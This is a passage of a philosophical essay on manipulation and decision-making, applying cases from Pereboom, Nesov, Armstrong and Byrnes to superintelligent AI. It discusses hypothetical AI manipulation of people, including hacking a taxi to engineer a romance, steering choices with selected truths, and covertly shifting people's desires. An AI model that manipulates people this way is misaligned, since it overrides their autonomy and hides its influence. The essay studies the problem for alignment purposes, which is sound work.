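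This would contradict Hieronymi's claim that scientists who make you walk by controlling your mind have to make you decide to walk. It also depends on how closely Plum resembles Peacocke's victim. In Peacocke's case, the neurophysiologist produces the impulses that move your arm after you have decided. In Pereboom's case, the neuroscientists press a button before Plum starts deliberating, and he then weighs his reasons, though more selfishly than usual. Pereboom compares the effect to hearing that your team has lost, which can make you less generous for a while but doesn't stop you from making decisions. Buckareff replies that nobody uses a lost match to bring about a particular choice.

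But suppose a man knows that Plum will kill White if he learns that his team has lost, and tells him the score so that he will. Plum then thinks exactly as he would have if he had read the score in a newspaper. It is hard to believe that he makes a decision if he reads the newspaper but not if he hears the score from this man. Buckareff could say that his argument is only about people who interfere directly with the brain, and that the score is just another fact for Plum to respond to. But then the manipulator's intention to secure a particular outcome isn't enough to take a decision away from someone. The argument is most convincing if the neuroscientists steer Plum's thoughts throughout his deliberation, and less so if they press a button and leave.

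Buckareff also leaves open what to say about the programmed Plum and about Ernie. He concedes that Pereboom could start from the programmed Plum instead, though he suspects the argument would then be much weaker.

### Whether an overridden agent is still present

Nesov answered his critics similarly in the comments on *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*. He grants that a superintelligence could manipulate people overpoweringly, but says that in such a case "you are no longer present". A program still means what it did after somebody destroys the computer. In the same way, if a brainwasher replaces Mara with someone who responds differently, what Mara would decide in each situation is still a fact about Mara, and the brainwasher has not made her decision.

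One commenter asked what is no longer present, and whether it would come back if the superintelligence vanished. The commenter's example was someone who mindlessly repeats whatever a cult leader tells them. In a sense such followers are absent, but they have chosen to obey, and they reappear if they change that one choice.

Nesov's reply seems to give the wrong result if it treats these followers like Beth. They may never ask whether to give away their savings, but they have decided to do what the leader says, and they renew that decision every morning. How far they still decide for themselves depends on what would make them stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Fischer and Ravizza's test for this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz too much to stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000 or more. Her responses form a sensible pattern, even though she ignores some good reasons.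 If a follower would leave on discovering that the leader was a fraud, or would refuse to hurt a child, the follower is still deciding, though badly. If nothing would make the follower stop or refuse, it is more plausible that the leader is deciding for them.

Nesov has a better point about what such people lose. If you follow a rule only because a superintelligence gave it to you, you would have followed any other rule it gave you. The superintelligence then can't find out from you what you would have decided, because you are waiting for it to tell you.

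The same commenter imagined a superintelligence that wants to help someone find a spouse. It hacks a driverless taxi to make it bump into the person's car, when both that person and the taxi's passenger are looking for a partner. They fall in love and marry. The commenter thought this was just a fancier version of a friend seating two people together at dinner, and would count either as help if done skilfully. On Nesov's view, nobody has overridden the couple, so marrying was their own decision. This seems right, even if the superintelligence was certain that they would marry. The superintelligence resembles Diana, except that it arranged a meeting rather than a person. The couple might be furious to learn about the taxi, because the influence was hidden and they could have been hurt. But they could still ask themselves whether they wanted to stay married, and their answer wouldn't have to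 depend on how they met.

True information is a harder test. Suppose Mara's brother writes only what is true but chooses facts that will appeal to her. If she cares most about money, he writes about the pay, and if she cares most about company, he writes about the friendly office. She reads his letter, understands it and accepts. She is still present in the responses he studied, and the decision is hers, but he planned for the answer he wanted and got it. Nesov can say that the brother determined the outcome without deciding it, but that is what the critics were complaining about.

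The brother's success may also depend on Mara making a mistake. If she were perfectly rational and knew how he chose his facts, she would allow for what he had left out, and the limit on honest persuasion would apply. So if his letters would have persuaded her however bad the job was, she must have failed to allow for his omissions, which is close to what the trickery account describes. If the job is good, he could have shown her everything and she would still have accepted.

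These cases suggest that Nesov's reply is mostly a definition. If "present" means that nobody has overridden the person, then "no one can override a person who is present" is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Nesov comes close to admitting this when he writes that one has to define what a decision of yours would be before asking whether it remains yours. He also grants that the idea is not very useful for keeping people present, and recommends it for saying what we should want from a superintelligence.

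For his reply to be a finding, he would need a separate way to tell whether somebody is present. He could say, for example, that Mara is present as long as she still responds to other letters, offers and events as she did before. The claim that people who pass this test make their own decisions would have content and would probably be true. But it would be much less reassuring, because Mara passes the test while her brother steers her with true facts.

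### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

The brother can hardly avoid influencing Mara, because even if he doesn't write, his silence may affect her, and he may know how. Stuart Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, developed with Rebecca Gorman, is about when such knowledge becomes manipulation. On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported five nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing the report on, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong supposes that Petrov had porridge that morning and would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs.

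If we learn this about Petrov years later, his decision is no less his own. Armstrong argues that the same is true if somebody knew it at the time. A butler who knows how breakfast affects Petrov still has to serve him something or let him go hungry, and letting him go hungry would also have consequences. But if the butler chooses porridge in order to get a particular decision, he manipulates Petrov. Armstrong therefore proposes that an AI should be free to know how its actions will affect people's decisions, but should not take that influence into account when choosing its actions.

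The surgeon is in the butler's position, since patients need to hear the figures and one way of putting them has to come first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how options are presented, argue that choosing the more effective presentation can't be manipulative if some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. On a crowded underground train, passengers can't help bumping into one another. If a man on his way to a job interview uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

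One of Armstrong's readers objected that foreseeing harm is bad enough, even if you don't aim at it. If you give a child what looks like a water pistol, knowing that it fires something deadly, you are responsible for the deaths even though the child freely pulls the trigger. This is true, but it doesn't show that you manipulated the child. A butler who serves eggs because they are about to spoil, knowing that they will lead to a nuclear war, has done something far worse than most manipulators, but he isn't trying to get Petrov to decide anything. Another reader suggested that the butler tell Petrov what breakfast will do to him, so that Petrov can resist the influence if he wants to. This would help whether or not the butler was trying to influence Petrov's decision, though Petrov might not understand the explanation if the butler were much more intelligent than him.

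A third reader thought that a well-designed AI should serve the porridge on purpose, and Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clear exception. Even then, Petrov would eat the same breakfast, look at the same screen and have the same doubts about it as if the cook had chosen the porridge at random. The AI's purpose affects whether somebody has manipulated him, but he makes the decision himself either way.

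Another reader proposed a different test, based on the result. Suppose you ask an AI to help you buy shoes, and you would have ended up with blue ones whatever you had wanted at the start. Then the AI has probably manipulated you. By this test, the brother manipulates Mara with his true letters, because he has one ready for whatever she cares about. One objection is that the shop may have only blue shoes, in which case an honest assistant would also leave you with blue shoes or none.

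### Doubts about a robust definition

Armstrong wrote that it would be important to define this kind of indifference exactly. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough to make avoiding it one of an AI's goals. He thinks the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of the will. If Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the pressing back to what Bob wanted and stop there, even though his desires, like everyone's, have causes. The better an AI could predict people, the less use it would have for the idea of an uncaused will, so an instruction not to manipulate them might no longer restrain it.

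Byrnes also thinks that people often call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Someone who has learned to influence other people effectively will usually think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI might likewise regard itself as a helpful adviser while gradually changing what people want. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the change won't show whether they were manipulated, because successful brainwashing also leaves its victims glad.

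Byrnes finds problems with each definition he considers. One compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling people true facts can also change what they want. Another depends on whether the AI moves people towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect, but it isn't clear what unlimited time would do to a person. Byrnes sees more promise in a proposal like Armstrong's, that the AI should not aim at what people end up wanting. But he objects that a good teacher has to care what the pupil ends up believing, because explaining something difficult involves looking for the pupil's mistakes and working out how to correct them. Since people's desires depend on their beliefs, aiming at what they will believe is also a way of aiming at what they will want.

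One commenter thought a natural definition of manipulation probably exists. The commenter argued that intelligent systems solve large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that this would fail if the part working on one problem kept taking over the parts working on the others. Any general intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people busy with a detail usually keep the larger goal in mind. The commenter pointed out that people often forget it. Neither claimed to know what the definition would be.

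Byrnes's argument seems stronger against some uses of the concept than others. One can explain what Bob did without supposing that his will had no causes. You decided to ring a bell and pressed a button that you thought would ring it, but the button opened a trapdoor. Bob used your decision to get the trapdoor open, and this is true however many causes his wishes had.

Deception about a button is a simple case because you can be wrong about a fact. Much of what a teacher does also concerns facts. A friend who wants Mara to understand the firm's pension will correct her if she has overestimated it, even if this makes her less likely to accept, while her brother will keep quiet. So one can sometimes tell teaching from steering by whether the influencer also corrects mistakes that favour the outcome they want. But this test doesn't help if her brother tries to make her care more about money,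 because there may be no correct amount for her to care.
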